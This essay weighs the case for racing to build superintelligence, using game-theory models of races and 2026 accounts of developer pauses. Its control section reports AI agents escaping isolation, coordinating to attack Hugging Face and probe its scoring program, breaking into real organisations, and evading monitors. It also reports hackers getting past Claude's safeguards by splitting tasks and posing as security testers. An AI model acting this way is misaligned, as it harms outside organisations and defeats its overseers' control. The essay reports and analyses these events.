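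He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He also acknowledges that such surveillance could help despots and that a captured world government might never allow an alternative. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue. The first objection is weak against the bomb example, where a few thousand willing people would be more than enough to cause a catastrophe, but stronger against weapons that take a team of experts years to make. The second is right in principle, though stopping a technology worldwide would need much of the same enforcement.

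AI enforcement could start with large data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide. Pilz and colleagues think that overseeing them could address the most severe risks "at least for a time". But enforcement gets harder as training requires fewer chips. If algorithmic efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a model that needs 100,000 chips to train today will need 10,000 in two years and 100 in six, even if chips do not improve. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary office buildings as well as the few dozen large sites they started with.

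Some people have proposed a single decisive action instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, calls this a pivotal act. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he gave the example of using a powerful AI to destroy all the world's graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. He meant this to show how drastic the act would have to be, not as a plan. Destroying the chips would stop every rival at once, including any that nobody had found. But factories could make new chips, and people would still know how to use them, so the leader would have to repeat the act or police the world afterwards.

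Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had argued earlier that year in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that planning such an act makes the world more dangerous even before anyone carries it out. Other developers would have less reason to trust or cooperate with a group that meant to shut them down by force. Yudkowsky's proposal also requires an AI that is powerful enough to overwhelm every government but still obeys its builders.

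Enforcement therefore depends on other claims in the case for racing. With the power the United States has now, a leader could probably shut down a terrorist group's computers or pressure a small country into accepting inspectors. Forcing China to accept inspectors would take a decisive strategic advantage, which a six-month lead is unlikely to provide. Bostrom's argument supports strong policing and global governance, but countries might also create these by treaty, so the argument doesn't require a race.

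### Misuse that begins with the leader

Most people who misuse AI do not need to build or steal a model, because they can use one that the leader sells. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces and pretending to work for a security company. A longer lead would not have helped, since the attackers were using one of the leader's models.

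Better safeguards would help, but safeguards against hacking are difficult to design because security testers and criminals ask for much the same things. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos Preview. A developer can still switch off a model that runs only on computers it controls. The US government relied on this in 2026 when, according to Anthropic, it issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such an order comes after somebody has noticed a problem, and it cannot undo an attack that has already happened.

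None of this protects anyone from the leader itself. A leader that denies others a capability still has it, and one that looks for flaws in the world's software learns about them before the owners do and may exploit them instead of reporting them. The National Security Agency reportedly exploited the Windows flaw behind the WannaCry attack for more than five years before it told Microsoft. A government with the best AI could be tempted to do the same with thousands of flaws at once.

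## What game theory says about racing and restraint

Even people who doubt that a leader could stop misuse may want their country to race, because they fear that a rival will otherwise get there first. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because breaking out of one would be too easy and too tempting. Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose. In their models, a pause can hold if both sides think that losing control of AI is likely enough and bad enough. But it also takes trust, and a country that is behind has more reason to break a pause than one that is ahead.

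### Two dilemmas

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced than that both did. In a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, both sides prefer mutual restraint to racing, but each races if it expects the other to. The table shows one country's payoffs, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
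|---|---|---|
| **The country holds back** | 3 in a prisoner's dilemma, 4 in a trust dilemma | 0 in both |
| **The country races** | 4 in a prisoner's dilemma, 3 in a trust dilemma | 2 in both |

The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma differ only in whether a country gains by racing when its rival holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma it does, so it would break an agreement even if it were certain that the rival would keep it. In a trust dilemma it would lose by racing, so an agreement can last as long as each side believes the other will keep it.

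Game theorists call an outcome a Nash equilibrium if neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both sides to race, while in a trust dilemma mutual restraint is an equilibrium too. Whether a country in a trust dilemma should hold back depends on the payoffs and on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same. With the payoffs in the table, it should hold back if it thinks that likelihood is more than two-thirds.

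### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early model of an AI race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

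A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − h if another team wins safely, where h measures hostility. At h = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at h = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × h to it, so it gains ε × s × h/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε for nothing, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

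s = μ / (h × n)

or at complete safety, if that formula gives more than 1. More teams and more hostility therefore both mean fewer precautions. The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2, where dropping every precaution makes up for half of the largest possible difference in capability.

| Teams and hostility | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
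|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, h = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, h = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, h = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, h = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Nobody knows what μ or h would be for AI, so these percentages are not forecasts. How they change with the number of teams and the hostility between them is more informative. A race between the United States and China has two teams and a lot of hostility. The race between American companies has more teams but probably less hostility, because a company that loses to a domestic competitor loses sales rather than its country's independence.

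Adding teams to the race can reduce the danger. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ = 5 and h = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

Most surprisingly, knowing each other's capabilities can make teams less careful. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety level, s, at its lead divided by h, the hostility between teams, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is only 0.1 ahead of a fully hostile rival (h = 1) chooses s = 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. A leader that did not know how close its rival was would usually be more careful.

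### When it helps to know a rival's progress

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add this to the model for two states. A state whose score is k points higher than its rival's wins with probability

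1 / (1 + e^(−m × k))

where e is about 2.718 and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 points gives a 55% chance of winning if m = 1, 77% if m = 6, and 98% if m = 20. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins.

When capabilities are made public, states that turn out to be far apart take more precautions, and states that turn out to be close take fewer. In the high-hostility example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy only when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6, and it is safer in less decisive races. They agree with Armstrong and colleagues that states would be at least as safe if they did not know even their own capability, though real states can hardly choose that.

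The atomic bomb shows what a change in decisiveness might look like. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. It spent far more on the project, kept it secret and put less weight on safety. The war could also explain much of this, so the example doesn't confirm the model.

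Other cases fit loosely. Sputnik publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States rushed its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not set off a race, but none of its neighbours could have built a bomb, so secrecy may have had little to do with it.

Governments and researchers test released AI models within days, so they know a lot about each other's progress. Under this game-theoretic model, that knowledge is probably good while research remains unpredictable. But an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a large one, making the race much more decisive. Close rivals might then behave more recklessly if they could see how close they were.

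### The Manhattan Trap

In these models, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the opposite concern, that a race could threaten the survival of the country that wins it. They accept, as supporters of racing do, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They argue that anyone who believes both should not want a race.

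One argument against racing is that if superintelligence would give its builder a decisive military advantage, a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. The winner would also face a greater danger from its own system, since an AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its builder's army if it got out of control. Moving fast enough to outrun other states would also leave little time to learn to control the AI.

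The last part is that a country racing to protect democracy could lose its own by winning. Whoever commanded a system that could overpower China could also overpower the American courts, Congress and voters. A race would increase this risk, because the project would have to move quickly, in secret and without public debate.

Racing to build AGI achieves little if the rival can keep up by stealing the project's work, but if spies can't steal it, the rival has more reason to use force.

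The argument works best against Aschenbrenner, who expects both decisive power and a very fast takeoff. It is weaker against someone who expects a valuable but limited advantage, such as better hacking or faster economic growth, because that person has less reason to race but also much less to fear from it. Katzke and Futerman accept this limit, saying that seeking a general lead in technology need not involve a race to superintelligence. They take no position on how likely loss of control is.

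One paper concludes that the race is a trust dilemma. In its example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts its text.) With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Countries could then hold back despite a good deal of doubt about each other, and inspections would not have to be perfect.

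Another of their examples shows how a state could still choose to race. Suppose the United States is close to superintelligence and thinks building it carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States stops, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival would then go ahead, since 10% is less than 20%. If an agreement could cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, the same government would stop.

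### Rulers who would rather win

The trust dilemma depends on each state preferring mutual restraint to winning alone. Katzke and Futerman base this preference on the assumption that states want security, not expansion. But a ruler may want to win, and Trump's remarks about AI suggest that he does. If even one ruler prefers winning alone to mutual restraint, a pause is unstable because that ruler would break it.

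Voters and judges have good reason to fear an AI that would let a president ignore them. Katzke and Futerman count this political danger as a harm to the state, but a president deciding whether to race might see it as a benefit. Company heads also have their own reasons to continue, including money and fame.

A simple calculation shows how strong the wish to win would have to be. It comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Let v be how good it is to win safely, d how bad a catastrophe is, and q the chance that the winner loses control. If the rival has stopped, a country that also stops gets 0. One that races gets v with probability 1 − q and loses d with probability q. It gains by breaking the pause only if

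q < v / (v + d)

The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the probability of catastrophe is below a certain threshold, and a trust dilemma if it is above it. The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 50% if catastrophe is only as bad as victory is good.

The post is a response to Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. On this calculation, he is right only about people who want victory at least as much as they fear catastrophe. Most people presumably do not, but one commenter points out that a decision-maker might expect superintelligence to save him from ageing and death, which could make v very large.

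The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, because a rival that has stopped cannot win. Fear of coming second is therefore no reason to break a pause that the other side is keeping. But the worse losing would be, the more a country needs to trust its rival before stopping. Suppose that q is 20%, catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and each side would have an even chance in a mutual race. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should stop when it thinks the rival is at least 44% likely to stop. If losing is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 62%. So if Clayton is right that the risk of not being first is high, that is a reason to want good evidence about whether China would stop, but not by itself a reason to reject a pause.

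### How bad must a catastrophe be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when a pause serves each country's interest if one country is ahead. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or pause. Their model uses five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap: how far ahead the frontrunner is, starting from 0 at parity |
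| W | Winner's advantage: 0 if losing safely is as good as winning, 1 if the loser gets nothing |
| C | Cost of lost control: how bad a catastrophe is, in multiples of the value of a safe win |
| σ | Uncertainty: how much luck affects who wins |
| s | Safety: 1 for a state that pauses, 0.85 for one that races |

If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

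A state that races while the other pauses gets a speed boost of

B = (1 − s) / σ

The frontrunner does better by pausing against a rival that pauses if

C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

and against a rival that races if

C ≥ (sW / (1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

For the laggard, P replaces (1 − P). (One intermediate equation in the paper's appendix has a sign error, but these final thresholds are correct.)

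If two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, so pausing is worth 0.5 to each. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning to 82%, but 15% of its wins end in catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This falls below 0.5 when C is above about 1.6. For mutual restraint to be stable, a catastrophe therefore has to be only about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

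Pausing alone is much harder to justify. If both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses, the other wins 82% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 12%. The state that pauses gives up most of its chance of winning to reduce the risk by about three percentage points, which is worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9.

So at parity, both states race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if C is above 8.9. Between those values, they face a trust dilemma. The next table shows how the thresholds change.

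| Case | Pauses if the other pauses, when C is above | Pauses even if the other races, when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Parity, more luck (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Parity, smaller prize (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Frontrunner, Δ = 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | any value | 1.4 |
| Laggard, Δ = 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A smaller prize makes a pause easier to sustain, so doubts about whether AGI would bring decisive power also support restraint. More luck helps too, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chances. (σ is the inverse of decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.)

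### A careful leader and a reckless follower

When one state is ahead, the two states' interests diverge. At Δ = 0.2, the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, so it has little to gain from taking risks. Once C is above about 1.4, it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both pause, but a 38% chance if it races while the leader pauses, so it keeps racing until C is above about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these two values of C "Subversion", because the laggard takes advantage of the leader's caution.

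Within that range, the leader accepts a 38% chance of losing because racing would be worse for it. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 38% of 15%, or about 6%, compared with 15% in a mutual race. A president might find this hard to defend in public, since voters would see a rival catching up but not the catastrophe that had been avoided. Supporters of racing also fear this situation when they oppose a slowdown by America alone.

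A laggard might not use a risky technology if it disliked the leader less. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*'s model, a laggard facing a moderately hostile leader does not use such a technology unless it catches up first. The leader can also offer the laggard a pact like the one modeled in *The IAEA Solution*, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because both sides would lose by leaving it.

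### What the 15% hides

The results depend heavily on the assumption that a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. But those researchers were judging the risk from advanced AI in general, and the model's figure should include only the risk added by racing instead of pausing. If careful development is also dangerous, racing may add much less than 15 percentage points.

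The model also uses a single number, s, to set both the risk and the speed of racing. A lower s makes racing riskier and faster, so a race with little risk brings little speed. If the two were separate, and racing gave the same speed boost with a 1% risk, two equal states would keep a mutual pause only if a catastrophe were at least 38 times as bad as a safe win is good, instead of 1.6 times. So someone who thinks racing adds little danger can accept all the mathematics and still want to race.

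"Pause" is a misleading name for the safer choice. When both states pause in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence, without risk. Pausing is therefore closer to careful development than to the ban that Roussel and colleagues want to defend. Under a real ban, neither state would win, and a state that broke the ban would face no competitor. Suppose that two equal states valued such a ban at 0.5, the same as an even chance of a safe win. Breaking it would be worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so the ban would hold only if C were above about 2.3. This condition is stricter than requiring C to be above 1.6, but it might still be met.

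The same feature affects what σ means. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it, and σ affects only who does. They also acknowledge that the game is played once, by two states that each act like a single person. A real government can change its policy after an election or an accident that serves as a warning.

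The paper's claim that leaders increasingly fear losing control is less well supported. Its evidence is open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed, but American policy has since moved towards winning a race. The paper is also an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. This does not affect the mathematics, but it is a reason to check the assumptions that favour a ban.

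### When one side's caution achieves nothing

Three researchers at RAND reach a less hopeful result about one-sided restraint. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two equal countries that choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the careful country wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

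(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and a trust dilemma when c is larger. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the dividing line is c = 2.4.

In the models by Roussel and colleagues and by Abraham and colleagues, mutual restraint is stable if a catastrophe would do enough harm. The models differ on what happens if the rival is already racing. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, the harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country that slows down alone reduces its chance of winning without making anyone safer. A mutual race therefore remains stable however terrible the catastrophe would be. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, only the winner's precautions matter, so a careful country makes the world safer whenever it wins, and it will choose to be careful alone if the harm, C, is large enough.

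Which model is more realistic depends on whether the first superintelligence would stop later ones. If it would, only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser still builds its own system, or if a careless project can cause a disaster before anyone wins, the RAND model is more realistic. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a case in between, in which both sides' precautions count. Each side then has less reason to be careful, because its safety work protects it only partly. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, hostility is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, the states can choose up to 45% less safety than if only the winner's precautions counted.

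Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and countries earn something from the AI they have so far. Let G be how much more a country earns per round by being careful alongside a careful rival than by accelerating alone. If each country sticks to one strategy until AGI arrives, restraint is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < G

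With the numbers above and c = 1, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint still holds as long as careful development yields at least 0.16 more. If the chance is 50%, it has to yield at least 1.4 more. Restraint is therefore easier to arrange while AGI seems far away, when governments also see the least need for it.

Earnings can also work against restraint. AI companies make money by releasing better models sooner, so G may well be negative. If acceleration earns 1 more per round than restraint and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint is stable only if the shared cost exceeds 11.4, compared with 2.4 in the single-round game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that cooperation could become possible once a model includes risks that build up over time.

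Countries could also threaten to punish cheating by accelerating permanently. In many repeated games such a threat deters cheating, because cheating brings a brief gain and a long punishment. But this game ends when someone builds AGI, so a country that expects to win in the next round has little reason to fear retaliation. The threat also works only if the rival can detect the cheating in time.

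## Whether the leader would keep control of its own system

The fifth claim in the case for racing is that the builder controls its AI system and can correct it when it goes wrong. In 2026 OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' computers without being asked to. Both companies then paused some of their work for weeks rather than months.

Supporters of racing argue that a large lead makes loss of control less likely. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a "healthy lead" so that it could give some of it up when safety required. Suppose two developers are level, and one finds that its newest system deceives its testers. If it stops to find out why, the other will pass it. A developer that is two years ahead can stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead. It can also choose when to pause, which would probably be during an intelligence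 explosion, when new systems might arrive faster than anyone could check them.

A leader that is seven months ahead can pause development for at most seven months before it loses first place. An intelligence explosion would not extend that time if the follower sped up in the same way. A company can pause for much less time than its country can, since OpenAI was only one or two months ahead of its American competitors in May.

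Critics reply that the race that gives a developer its lead also makes it unwilling to use that lead to slow down. A developer that has hired staff and raised money on the promise of staying ahead will find it hard to stop. It doesn't know exactly how close its rivals are, and the warning signs will probably be ambiguous, so someone can always make a case for carrying on. Formal race models support this argument, because the leader in them takes fewer precautions the smaller its lead is. Building AGI first also protects nobody if the developer cannot control it. Rendall and colleagues point out that superintelligence might put one state at the top of the international order, but that a system that escaped control could take that place itself.

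Both sides can agree that a large lead is safer than a small one if nothing else changes. They disagree about whether a leader would use the lead for safety, and whether trying to get it makes everyone go faster.

### Why control is uncertain

Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than by writing aims into it. Training adjusts the model to produce more of that behaviour, but different aims can lead to the same behaviour. A model that answers honestly because it values honesty looks just like one that does so because graders reward honest answers. The difference appears only when the model could score higher by cheating, or when nobody seems to be checking.

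Testing gives limited assurance that a model is safe. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000. Testers who watch it do 1,000 tasks have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it a million tasks, it will do something dangerous about 100 times. Models can also often tell when they are being tested, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that this was becoming more common. A model that recognizes tests could pass them all by behaving well only while being tested.

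Aschenbrenner hoped that AI systems would do much of the research on controlling their successors. Safety work could then speed up along with everything else, but developers would have to trust the systems doing it.

### The incidents of 2026

The most serious known case began as a test of hacking ability. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published reports about it on 26 August. OpenAI had meant about 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Some ran experiments that hurt their own chances in the test but helped the group, according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026).

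METR concluded that the agents used the attack mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, and much less to steal the answers. One would expect this if training had taught them to get high scores by any available means, but the attack does not prove that it did.

A developer cannot correct a system if it doesn't know what the system is doing. It took OpenAI until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, to find that its own agents had probably carried it out.

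Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had misconfigured. The incidents went back to April. According to Anadolu Agency, the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally, and malware from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

That month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. This case is more encouraging than the others because the developer found the fault before release and acted on it.

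The break-ins happened in hacking tests, where the developers wanted the models to attack something, so the break-ins were partly failures of the barriers around the tests. They did little damage but were not rare. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

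Amodei thinks the next such attack could be much worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one person's estimate about a competitor's failure, but he wrote that every developer, including his company, Anthropic, should act as if the attack had happened to it.

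### How long the developers paused

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. For two weeks it stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. (Reinforcement learning rewards a model when it succeeds at a task.) It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also moved resources towards safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI started to release GPT-6 Astra six days after the large run began.

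The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used this pause to have teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through flaws OpenAI had not known about. OpenAI fixed the flaws, blocked internet access and improved its monitoring. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them.

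Two outside evaluators, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, said on 22 October that a trial review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said that it had fixed every weakness affecting its safeguards for released products, but the evaluators had not verified this, The Straits Times reported. These repairs strengthen the barriers around the models, but training a model that does not attack the barriers is a separate problem that will probably take longer to solve.

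Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped outside hacking evaluations and suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It made a longer delay in the autumn by moving its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its aims match what its developers intend. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

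| Developer and date | What stopped | Length | What the pause left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | 2 weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Other kinds of work |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments and outside hacking evaluations | Several weeks | Lower-risk training |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Less capable models |
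| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Models already on sale |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would use up between 12% and 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over China, and possibly all of a one- or two-month lead over an American competitor. One commenter on the post said that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, the pause may not have set Anthropic back much against its main rival.

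Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the delay. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. The best evidence that the delay is real is the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, filed on 26 October, because it mentions a delay of "more than a month" and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

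Anthropic may have given up more time earlier in the year. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei said in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, and that this had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Of the 2026 cases, this is the closest to a developer giving up a healthy lead. But holding back a finished model delays its sale and doesn't necessarily delay the development of the next one.

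### The pressure to continue

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause. Its earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised to stop development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Semafor reported, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change puts the healthy-lead argument into practice and shows a weakness in it. The leading companies are usually so close together that the condition for pausing may never be met, and Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant. Its later decision to delay pretraining seems to have gone further than the policy required.

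Other people with the power to slow development did not want to. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested in September that the industry had no need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, he opposes slowing down because he thinks the United States must not lose its advantage over China. A president who thinks this way will want to protect a lead rather than give up some of it to slow development.

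Investors are another source of pressure, though there is little evidence that they punish delays. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Yet its shares rose about 7% on the morning the pretraining delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay.

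### Amodei's request for more time

Amodei now favours slowing down, but he thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because studying the alignment of those models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are capable enough to deceive and to attack computers, so researchers can learn from them. He believes "an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

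He cites the Hugging Face attack and the speed of progress as reasons for acting now. He writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. Anthropic reported in the same month that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. Both claims could be true if progress had sped up by half, for example, though "drastically" would be a strong word for that.

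Amodei calls his proposal "pacing the frontier", a phrase he shares with an open letter from AI company employees. Training would continue, but more slowly, under a plan with three steps:

1. Every leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Banks have had supervisors on their premises in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and OpenAI followed.
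2. Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help, since competition law may forbid some agreements of this kind.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. For China he describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

He does not want to slow down so much that China takes the lead. He expects Chinese projects to take the alignment risks that American companies try to prevent. He thinks that even if those projects avoided disaster, they could use AI to dominate democracies militarily. He therefore wants stricter chip controls and better protection against theft and distillation. In a passage that Qian quotes, he says these would give democracies "breathing room".

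His figures are hard to reconcile. Delaying a critical system by a year uses up a year of lead, whether developers stop completely for 12 months or work at half speed for 24. He wants a delay of 12 to 24 months but puts the lead over China at no more than 6 to 12. Unless China slows down too, the lead would run out before the safety work was finished. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to get from tighter controls would cover the delay, with little or nothing to spare.

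American developers may be able to slow down by more than their measured lead, because Chinese developers would then have less to copy. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without an agreement with China and still stay ahead. It estimates that the lead would be 13 or 14 months without any copying, so a one-year delay would leave a month or two. The actual margin would be smaller, since Chinese developers could keep learning for a while from models already on sale.

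Most safety rules would shorten the country's lead by far less than a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* made this point in November 2025 about bills that would, among other things, require the largest companies to disclose what their models may and may not do. Someone can therefore support a good deal of regulation without first deciding how much of the lead the country can safely lose.

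In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a law requiring risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and limits on speed. He also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research can go ahead during that time. He wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

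### Too slow or too fast

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Waiting 14 days for each would add at most 12 weeks, and less if researchers made good use of the previous model while they waited. The legal wait that Amodei proposes would total 12 to 18 months over six generations. That is close to the time he asks for, so the length of the delay depends much more on Congress than on Anthropic's experiment.

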